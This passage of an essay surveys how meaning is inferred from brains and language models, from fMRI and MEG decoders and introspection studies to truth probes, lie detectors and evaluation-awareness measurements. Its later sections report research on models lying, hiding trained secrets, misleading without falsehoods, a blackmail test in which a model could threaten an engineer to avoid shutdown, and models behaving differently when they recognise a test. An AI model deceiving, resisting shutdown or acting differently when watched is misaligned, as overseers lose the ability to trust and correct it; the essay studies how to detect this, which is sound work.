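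Other passages were further off. When the narrator said "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" for the same listener. When the narrator finally lit her cigarette, it produced text about a man filling a needle with blood. The decoded text resembled the real story more than expected by chance 72% to 82% of the time. People who read only the decoded text could answer nine of sixteen questions about the story.

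The decoder also worked without any speech. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), it could identify which of five short stories a person was imagining and roughly describe silent films as people watched them. When participants named animals in their heads while a story played, it could not reproduce the story. The decoder seems to depend on what people attend to rather than what they hear, as we would want from a measure of meaning. At the time, each decoder worked only for the person whose data it was trained on. Researchers have since transferred decoders between people by aligning their brain responses to silent films, as *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* reports.

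These results are good evidence that a scan contains the gist of what someone is thinking about, but much weaker evidence about details. Alexander Huth, who led the research, said of the decoder, "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom" (Science News, *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans*). In the "Door!" example, the bystander probably knows the gist already and needs to know who should do what to the door.

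### Scores that hardly need a brain

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) and electroencephalography (EEG) record the brain's magnetic and electrical signals from outside the skull. They track nerve activity much faster than fMRI, so researchers can try to decode single words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 723 people who read or listened to five million words in total. Their software took the three seconds of recording from the start of each word, then predicted all the words in a sentence together.

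*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) reports a flaw in this method. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows share most of their signal. A network can infer how far one window is shifted from the next, and therefore roughly how long each word lasted. This helps it guess the word, since "the" is usually much shorter than "yesterday". Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the recordings with an artificial signal unrelated to the brain and got almost the same score. Zhang, Li and colleagues got a similar result with random noise in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026).

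| Test, with 50 possible words | Brain recordings | Signals with no brain data |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, timing clue available (Jayalath and Parker Jones) | 22.3% | 22.0% |
| First choice correct, timing clue removed (Jayalath and Parker Jones) | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Correct word in top ten, timing clue available (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.7% | 63.2% |

In the last test, a network that received only the length of each word did almost as well, at 60.9%. Zhang and colleagues then designed a stricter test, in which the software no longer received the start times of words and sentences. Brain recordings clearly outperformed noise in only one of three datasets, and only by a small margin. The researchers did not test fMRI, so the finding does not directly apply to Tang and colleagues' decoder.

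The recordings do contain some information about words. Jayalath and Parker Jones had their software decode each word separately, combine five recordings of the same word and use a language model to favour likely sentences. The software got 36.6% of words wrong on a set of 100 sentences, compared with 65.6% with only one recording of each word. However, it chose from only 92 words and was given each word's start time.

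Decoders of typing have done better. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average error of 29% of characters for volunteers who typed sentences they had memorised. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system, using recordings of nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in all. The later version got 39% of words wrong on average, and for the best participant it decoded half the sentences with at most one wrong word. But much of the signal probably comes from planning finger movements. Even a perfect transcript would provide only the expression, and we would still have to work out its meaning.

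*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested decoders on one person and five words. The decoders identified silently read words 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They did essentially no better than chance when the person said the words inwardly, which would be closer to what someone means to say. The signal for reading came mainly from the visual part of the brain, about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so it may have reflected what the word looked like rather than what it meant.

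### A language model as the measure of meaning

Tang and colleagues represented the meaning of a story by the activations of a language model. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained a network to predict the word embeddings of another language model, T5. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) maps brain recordings directly to an embedding of a whole sentence. Neuroscientists are thus interpreting brains with language models, which interpretability researchers in turn interpret with human concepts.

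There is evidence that brains and language models are alike enough for this to be useful. In *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, researchers recorded from electrodes inside the brains of three people as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They could predict the brain's response to a word they had left out when fitting the predictor, using only its position relative to other words in a language model's embeddings. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models predict such recordings better.

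Researchers know which words the people heard and which words the model received, so using a language model to decode brain activity isn't circular. But the model limits what a decoder can find. If its activations are nearly the same for two thoughts, the decoder will have trouble separating them, however different they are in the brain. And if the activations mostly reflect the topic of a passage, the decoder can succeed by matching topics.

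J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein raised a more general objection in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). They argue that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is not strong evidence that the pattern represents it, although neuroscientists often assume it is. A decoder receives signals from many places at once, along with labels that the experimenter supplies, and it may combine the signals in a way that no part of the brain does. To show that the brain uses the information, researchers need to link it to behaviour. For example, pictures of animals that are harder for the decoder to classify should also take the person longer to recognise. Similarly, a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information that was decoded, but brain researchers have fewer ways to test for such use than researchers who study models.

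Recordings from single neurons give a more detailed view. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her masked as Catwoman and to her written name. It behaved much like the spider neuron in CLIP and can be interpreted in the same ways. Patients in such studies see perhaps a hundred pictures, so the neuron might also respond to many things they weren't shown.

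*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports electrode recordings of single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while patients listened to sentences and stories. Some neurons responded selectively to words from one broad area of meaning, such as food or animals. Their responses depended on the sentence and could differ for words that sound the same, such as "son" and "sun", which is good evidence that the neurons respond to more than sound. However, knowing that a word concerned an animal is much less than knowing what the speaker meant, and a neuron that responds selectively to animal words could also be responding to the topic.

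### Asking the speaker

Asking the woman what she meant would be much easier, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) is the classic case against trusting such answers. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

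Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same plausible theories an outsider would use. But they were writing about the causes of behaviour, and they accepted that people know better than others what they are attending to and what they plan to do. What someone means by a remark is more like a plan than a hidden cause. The woman may know that she wants the door open without knowing why she shouted "Door!" rather than "Help!"

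Later experiments make even this knowledge look less secure. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. Some people who missed a swap justified their "choice" with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

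Andreas Lind and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment with speech. Participants named the colours in which words appeared and heard their own voices through headphones. Occasionally, the researchers replaced what a participant had just said with a recording of the same person naming a different colour, so that someone who said "grey" heard "green". When the replacement was timed best, participants failed to notice about two-thirds of the changes, and in 85% of those cases they accepted the word they heard as their own. Lind and colleagues suggest that speakers partly work out what they have said by listening to themselves. That is plausible for single words in a tedious task, but it is harder to believe that the woman with the boxes would conclude she was hungry from hearing herself ask for a sandwich.

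Introspection also has defenders. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report accurately when they say what is on their mind during a task, and much less accurately when they explain their reasons afterwards. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but had a trained interviewer help people describe how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, people detected 80% of the swaps. A speaker's report is therefore decent evidence of what they meant, especially if we ask promptly and don't ask for reasons.

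Even a good report of what a speaker meant is made of words that we have to interpret. If the man who calls windows "doors" sincerely tells us that he meant the door, we still have to work out what he means by "door".

### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a thought experiment about whether a word's meaning could be something private to each speaker. Everyone in a community has a box and calls what is inside it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If people still manage to use the word "beetle" with one another, its meaning in their language can't be the thing in the box.

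Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that words like "pain" get their meaning by naming a private object that each of us knows only from our own case. On that view, he wrote, the object "drops out of consideration as irrelevant". He wasn't denying that people have pains.

He supports this with the example of a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs and has no other way to explain what "S" means. If the person feels sure on Tuesday that the sensation is the same as Monday's, there is no difference between being right and seeming right. Checking by trying to remember Monday's sensation again would be like buying a second copy of the newspaper to check the first.

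Critics reply that memory can also fail in public. Two friends who name a tree "T" may both misremember which tree it was. But they can usually check in some other way. If they know that T was an oak, for example, and the forest has only one oak, they can identify it. Defenders of Wittgenstein add that the trouble with "S" is that nothing would count as remembering it correctly, not that the diarist might misremember. Kripke's problem about plus and quus grew out of his reading of the Philosophical Investigations, the book that contains the diary example.

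If Wittgenstein is right, opening the boxes wouldn't tell us what "beetle" means, but his argument works best for contents that make no difference to how anyone uses the word. Suppose a child thinks that spiders are beetles. This belief is in her head, and it will lead her to call a spider a beetle when she first sees one. A scan that revealed the belief beforehand would tell us something about how she uses the word. So although the argument seems to count against looking for a model's meanings in its activations, it gives us no reason to ignore internal states that guide use. It does suggest that those states matter to meaning because of the use they guide.

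### How many concepts of a finch

Looking to shared usage assumes that people share it. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested that assumption with ten animals and ten American politicians. Each of 1,799 people received one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" They answered every question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

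People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't just guessing. To estimate how many concepts lay behind the answers, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts people into groups. It starts with a preference for fewer groups. Before it considers any answers, the probability of a particular sorting of n people into groups of sizes x₁, x₂, …, xₖ is

(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

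where 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. With ten people, putting everyone in one group has a probability of 1 in 10, and putting everyone in a group of their own has a probability of about 1 in 3.6 million. The answers then have to justify each extra group. The model expects two members of a group to agree with each other 88% of the time, as often as people agreed with themselves.

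Marti and colleagues found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Two people chosen at random had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a concept of a given animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. The researchers also estimated that the whole population has roughly 5 to 50 concepts per word, using a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of species. If many groups have only one member, the sample has probably missed others. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

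Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across the twenty words, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose the whale and the rest choose the penguin, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is always at least 50%. A 70–30 split, for example, gives 58%. The 33% figure must therefore measure something other than how often pairs of people gave the same answer, though the groups don't depend on it.

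It is also debatable whether the groups differ in what they mean by "finch". One person may compare animals by size and another by where they live, although both would identify the same birds in a garden as finches. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgments depend on how people compare things, and that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may disagree about "graceful" rather than about seals. The study is good evidence that the associations around a common word vary from person to person, which matters if meaning is inferential role. It provides little evidence that people refer to different animals, because people with different associations can still refer to the same thing. A blind person's "yellow", for example, refers to the same colour as everyone else's.

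People were poor at predicting how many others would agree with them. Unless agreement was very high, they guessed that about two-thirds would give the same answer, whatever the true proportion was. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared typically thought they were in the majority.

### How conversation copes

Conversation can work even when concepts vary this much and people don't notice, partly because most conversations need only a small part of a concept. Two neighbours who say there is a finch on the feeder don't have to agree about whether finches are more like chickens or eagles. They can also see the bird, so they can check that they are talking about the same thing.

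People usually repair communication problems quickly. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) studied informal conversation in twelve languages for *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. On average, a listener asked for clarification about once every 1.4 minutes. Some requests are open, like "Huh?", some ask about one part of what the speaker said, like "Which door?", and others offer an interpretation to confirm, like "You mean the fire exit?" In the last kind, the listener tests a hypothesis about the speaker's meaning, and the speaker accepts or corrects it.

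Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observed how pairs of people settle on an expression. One person had to describe twelve abstract figures so that a partner behind a screen could put copies of them in the same order. Each pair did the task six times. Speakers used about 41 words per figure the first time and about 8 the last time. One speaker first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and later called it "the ice skater". Neither person knew exactly how the other saw the figure, but they could find out whether they had put the figures in the same order.

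Rhee argues that we generally attribute reference to other people based on their behavior. We can't access anyone else's memories or images of Paris, so we decide that someone is talking about Paris because they answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and can return to the topic later.

This public evidence doesn't eliminate strange readings like Quine's rabbit parts. It also works less well for words like "peace" or "equity", where people may argue for years without a shared object to point at. People sometimes settle disputes about meaning by decree. Marti and colleagues mention an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable rather than a fruit for tax purposes, because people ordinarily called tomatoes vegetables.

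### Comparing people with models

Models are in one respect much easier to interpret than people, because researchers can record every number a model computes. A single point in an fMRI image combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers can also copy a model, give both copies the same prompt and change one direction in one copy's internal representations. They can't run this comparison on a person, because hearing a sentence once can affect how the person responds to it the second time. Surgeons can interrupt a patient's speech by stimulating a patch of the brain, but nobody can replace a person's thought of Texas with a thought of California, as researchers have done with the corresponding features in a model.

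Complete access to a system's internals doesn't guarantee a single interpretation. Tens of thousands of explanations fit one tiny "exclusive or" network. We have a great advantage in interpreting other people, because we are like them. The bystander at the door has arms, and he has carried heavy things and needed someone to open a door. He learned the word "door" around similar doors, from people who corrected his mistakes. He can work out what the woman means by asking himself what he would mean by shouting "Door!" in her place, and he will usually be right.

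Philosophers have long objected that this is an inference from a single case, like concluding that everyone's box contains a beetle because your own does. The objection would be strong if we knew nothing else about other people, but we know that they have similar brains and bodies and learned their language in similar ways, which gives us a reason to expect their words to work like ours. Marti and colleagues' results show that we rely on this expectation too much for details, as when we assume that others share our idea of a finch and many of them don't.

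When a person says "I can't open it, my arms are full", we infer that they have the kind of thoughts we would have if we said it. This inference is less secure for a language model, which may produce the same sentence because people in its training data wrote similar ones. It would be likely to do so whether or not its internal states resembled ours. But because models learn from human writing, we have some reason to expect their words to have roughly the same inferential roles as ours. We would not have that reason with an alien signal.

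Models can also take part in repair. If a model mentions "the door", a user can ask which one, offer an interpretation and correct the answer. This can work well for settling what an expression refers to in that conversation. But a model trained to please users may accept a wrong correction as readily as a right one, in which case its acceptance is weak evidence of what it meant.

We have to infer people's meanings too, so having to infer a model's is no special objection to attributing meanings to it. But this doesn't show that a model's answers deserve the trust we give a neighbour's. A few words and a glance at the boxes are usually enough with a neighbour, because we can take so much else for granted. When researchers study a model, they have to establish more of that background by testing, though they can also test much more of what goes on inside it.

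## What this means for claims about a model's beliefs and intentions

To trust a neighbour's answer, we have to understand her words and also judge whether she believes what she says and what she wants from us. People make the same judgments about language models, and some now cite activations as evidence that a model believes something, is lying, or knows someone is testing it.

### From active concepts to thoughts

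If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", as Chalmers points out. An interpreter has to know which proposition, or claim that can be true or false, the concepts form, and what attitude the model has to it. A model that represents a war starting might believe that it has started, want it to start, or suppose that it has in order to work out what would follow. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes.

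Chalmers proposes a long-term goal he calls thought logging. A thought logger would use the facts about a model's computations, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings, to list the model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could list every attitude, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or the moon is green, and endlessly many similar claims. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at the time or especially important. He expects the work to take decades.

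Existing tools can do a small part of what is needed to identify a model's beliefs and intentions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together the probes could recover that Greg lives in Italy, not just that "Greg" and "Italy" were active. But they don't show whether the model believes or intends what it represents. Researchers can label statements as true or false to train a probe, but they have no list of a model's goals to use in the same way.

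Some people deny that models have beliefs at all. Chalmers avoids much of that dispute by using a less demanding notion, by which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. In this sense, a model believes something if, roughly, it has a state that guides its actions as a belief would.

### Probes for truth

Researchers have tried harder to detect belief than any other attitude, usually by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and the probes also worked on topics left out of the training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and then tested them on statements containing "not".

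The probes classified 81% to 83% of ordinary scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%. A score below 50% suggests that the probes largely ignored the "not". They may have learned to detect whether the things a sentence mentions belong together, such as the earth, the sun and orbiting, which is a good guide to truth only when the sentence isn't negated.

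Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) described activations in a way that explains how this can happen:

activation ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind, and g and q are two directions. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. If all the training statements are ordinary, p is always +1, so a probe can tell true statements from false ones by using g, q or a mixture. For negated statements, the last term changes sign, so a probe that relies on q gets the answers backwards.

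*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. At layer 7 of a 32-layer Llama model, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. In the early layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated sentences almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, where g dominated, such a probe classified them well. This is progress, but it doesn't fully explain the older failure reported by Levinstein and Herrmann, because they used late layers.

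The better probes have limits too. Poulis and colleagues scored them by how often they rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. One trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained relevant information that the first probe's direction did not capture. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the best direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Anyone who calls a single direction "what the model believes" has to explain why it should depend on the topic and on whether a question comes before the statement.

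### True, commonly said or likely

A probe that handles negation may still track something other than truth, because most true statements in a training set have other things in common.

| What the probe may track | Statement that would help separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| What people commonly say | A popular myth, such as that goldfish forget everything within seconds |
| Likely text | A true statement that hardly anyone would write, such as "Paris is not in Australia" |
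| What the people who wrote the labels believe | Something the model has worked out and they have not |

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. It also finds that the direction separating falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods is nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This counts against the first rival in the table, at least for past beliefs.

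*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction like g to Qwen3-32B, using facts about cities, Spanish translations, and the negations of both. When applied to 15 further-trained models, the direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements. Further training had taught each model to accept one of four descriptions of the world. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating the claims lowered the scores of those from a model's own world and raised the scores of those from the other worlds. The direction therefore seems to follow what a particular model has learned and not just what people commonly say. But training on a description also makes its claims more likely as text and their denials less likely, so this test does not rule out the second rival. The direction is also less reliable for single statements than the scores suggest. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of false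 statements, it typically identified only half of the true ones.

### Probes for lies

If lying means asserting something you believe to be false, a lie detector has to identify both what a model asserts and what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did You Lie?* that this makes lie detectors hard to test, because testers must first show that a model believes the opposite of what it writes, which is already a form of lie detection. A model trained to write that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned to write it by reflex, with no belief either way.

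The researchers first took 31 open models that answered a question correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave them a reason or an instruction to lie. Next they trained 13 models to hide something, such as what they had inferred about the user's gender. These models discussed the secret in the reasoning they wrote before answering, then denied it in the answer. Three detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median accuracies between 81% and 85% on the prompted lies, but between 50% and 65% on the trained ones, where 50% is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning got 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

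One of the probes still worked when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the further training itself disrupts the probe. But the probe may instead be partly detecting the instruction to conceal something, which is present only in the prompted cases. Cooney and colleagues also conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about when a model is lying, but may be useful alongside other tools.

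Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably mislead without stating anything false. A person who broke a door does the same by answering "Those hinges are very old" when asked what happened. The answer is deceptive because the speaker wants the listener to believe something false, and truth probes are not trained to detect goals like this.

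### Whether Claude knew it was being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 with their verbalizer, which describes activations in words. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer produced the description "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

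The researchers accept that they cannot observe whether the model believed it was being tested. They changed conditions that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether their measurement changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader read the verbalizer's descriptions for those tokens. They counted the whole transcript as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test.

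| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% (2 of 50) for internal coding sessions |
| Adding or subtracting a "being tested" direction | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

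According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. On seven of the ten evaluations with rates above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

These percentages do not estimate how often the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their measurement and the belief are "directionally related". A transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so a small error rate per description becomes a much larger one per transcript. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of being flagged by mistake, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. A 0.6% chance would be enough to produce the 26%. The measurement can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts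 than the model's own written reasoning did.

Changing the conditions is a sensible way to study something unobservable. The results are good evidence that the measurement tracks something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that this is a belief about being tested. The descriptions that counted as aware included "Consistent with swebench task format" and one that mentioned a "GPQA-style question", after a well-known science benchmark. A model could recognise these formats without believing it is being tested, just as a student revising with old exam papers recognises the format without thinking the exam has started. Both coding sessions that counted as aware were about designing evaluations, so the topic of testing can also trigger the measurement.

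The three changes do little to separate these readings. One realism edit turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty message from someone who had just run the experiment, which made the prompt less like a test, less like a benchmark and less artificial all at once. The steering direction came from comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not, so adding it might only introduce the topic of testing. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicts between honesty and confidentiality, is more careful in grading a model's written reasoning, where it uses a separate label for remarks that say only that the situation is constructed.

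### Separating a test from its format

To separate two readings, researchers need prompts where only one applies. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested a Llama model with four kinds of prompt. A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user requests, while a second probe was trained on all four kinds. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

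| Prompts | Standard probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual requests from users | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten in a benchmark's format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to detect the format. Devbunova concludes that the second probe had learned the difference between testing and real use. That conclusion seems too strong, because the casual test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues, which give a reader little reason to suspect a test. The second probe may instead have learned to detect which collection a text came from.

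*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts to test whether open models could tell evaluation from real use. Several models that had done fairly well on ordinary transcripts fell to about chance. The study also shows why behaviour may not be enough to determine what a model believes, because two opposite messages had nearly the same effect on how models behaved. When 35 models received harmful requests, they complied 18.0% of the time on average. Adding that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and adding that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%.

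For Claude, researchers could try prompts on which the rival readings make different predictions:

| Prompt | "I am being tested" | "This has a benchmark's format" | "This looks artificial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark question from a student who is revising | Low | High | Low |
| A natural request, with a credible notice that someone will grade the reply | High | Low | Low |
| A novelist's far-fetched scene, presented as fiction | Low | Low | High |

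The notice mentions grading, so the topic alone might raise the measurement. To check this, researchers could add a matched prompt whose notice is about grading a different assistant's reply. If the measurement rose only for the first notice, "I am being tested" would be by far the best of these readings.

### A translator or a simulator of people

These tests work because the experimenters know which situation the model is in. The problem is harder when the model has information that people don't. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

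In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage will look normal, but the system's internal states may still represent that the diamond is gone. To extract this information, we could train a reporter, a second network that reads those states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond there?" The reporter might learn to translate what the states represent about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the footage would say.

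| Diamond | Camera | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| There | Working | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Working | No | No |
| Gone | Shows a photograph of the diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply correct labels for the first two rows, and both reporters fit those labels perfectly. If the training data includes cases like the third row and the labellers are fooled, training will favour the simulator. This is underdetermination, because there is a fact about whether the diamond is there. The third rival to the truth probe raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

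We could stage some thefts, so that we know the answer even though the footage is misleading, and use those cases to reject the simulator. This test is good, but it covers only tricks that somebody has thought of. We could also prefer the simpler reporter, but if the system represents the vault very differently from how we do, translating its states may be more complicated than predicting what a person would say.

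### When a translation must exist

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. The theorem concerns latents, the unobserved quantities an agent uses to explain what it observes.

Suppose a person and an AI system both observe X₁ and X₂ and assign the same probabilities to every combination of observations. They may explain those observations with different latents, B for the person and A for the system. The theorem shows that A determines B if two conditions hold, redundancy and mediation. Redundancy means we can work out B from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Mediation means that once we know A, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂.

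The proof of the exact version is short. Fix a value of A, and let r be the probability that B then has some particular value b. We can work out B from X₁ and again from X₂. Given A, the two observations are independent, so the probability that both give b is r × r. But they always give the same answer, so this probability is also r. Therefore

r² = r

and r must be 0 or 1. Once A is fixed, B has only one possible value.

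For example, suppose someone picks one of two bent coins and tosses it a thousand times on Monday and a thousand times on Tuesday. You can almost certainly tell which coin it was from either day's tosses. Any latent in another agent's model that fully explains the connection between the two days must therefore determine the coin. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it fully explains this connection and can be recovered from either day's tosses alone. They also proved versions of the theorem for cases where these conditions hold only approximately.

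This is a promising answer to the worry that a system's concepts might be untranslatable, especially for things that leave many separate traces, as rabbits do. But the theorem's assumptions are demanding. It requires both agents to assign the same probabilities, but we would most want to question a system that predicts better than we do, and its probabilities would differ from ours. The theorem also assumes that both agents have the same observations, already matched up, which excludes Putnam's permutation by assumption. In the vault example, we need redundancy when the footage has been doctored, but it fails then because the footage no longer shows whether the diamond is there. Finally, the theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it, so we could still end up training the simulator.

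### Wording a finding

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. Often the problem was a verb such as "encodes". Suppose a model has just written "I'll be careful with this scenario", and researchers find a direction in its internal representations connected with being tested. They could describe the finding in several ways, each needing more evidence than the one before.

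| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Being tested" can be decoded here | A probe succeeds on new prompts and does better than on an untrained network |
| Changing this state changes what the model does | An intervention alters behaviour on the prompts tried, and random changes of the same size do not |
| The state represents being tested | The model uses the state in ways that suit a test, the state can be wrong, and prompts that separate the rival readings favour this one |
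| The model believes it is being tested | The state combines with different goals to produce different actions, and it changes when the model gets evidence that this is not a test |
| By "this scenario", the model means the test | The belief helps produce those words, and whatever else meaning requires, such as an intention or a history of use, is also in place |

The Opus 4.6 results support the first wording fairly well, with some doubt about whether "being tested" is the right label. The steering test showed that adding a direction changes the verbalizer's descriptions, but not that it changes the model's behaviour. To test the fourth wording, researchers could tell the model to answer in French if it is being tested and in English otherwise, then see whether changing the state changes the language of its answer. Whether the last wording is correct also depends on which theory of meaning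 is right, so experiments alone may not settle it.

Many people who work with models would reply that they need to predict and control the models, and can do so without settling what the models' states mean. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by progress on well-chosen practical tasks. If an alarm reliably goes off before a model does something dangerous, it may not matter whether the alarm detects lies or something that accompanies them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument about tests. If a task itself makes a model suspicious, and real users set the same task, the model will be suspicious in real use too, so the test can still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

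This reply is right about much practical work. Chalmers accepts that a description of a model's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than a list of its beliefs and goals, though he thinks it may leave people without an explanation they can understand. But prediction also depends on choosing between some of the rival readings. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. The lie detectors, for example, did well on lies that models were prompted to tell and poorly on lies they were trained to tell. Similarly, if Claude is careful only when it recognises a benchmark's format, it may be careless with a plainly worded request, whether the request comes from a real user or a test. If it is careful when it believes someone is testing it, the plainly worded test may make it careful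 too. An engineer needs to know which of these readings is right because they predict different behaviour, whereas the difference between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts never affects what a model will do.
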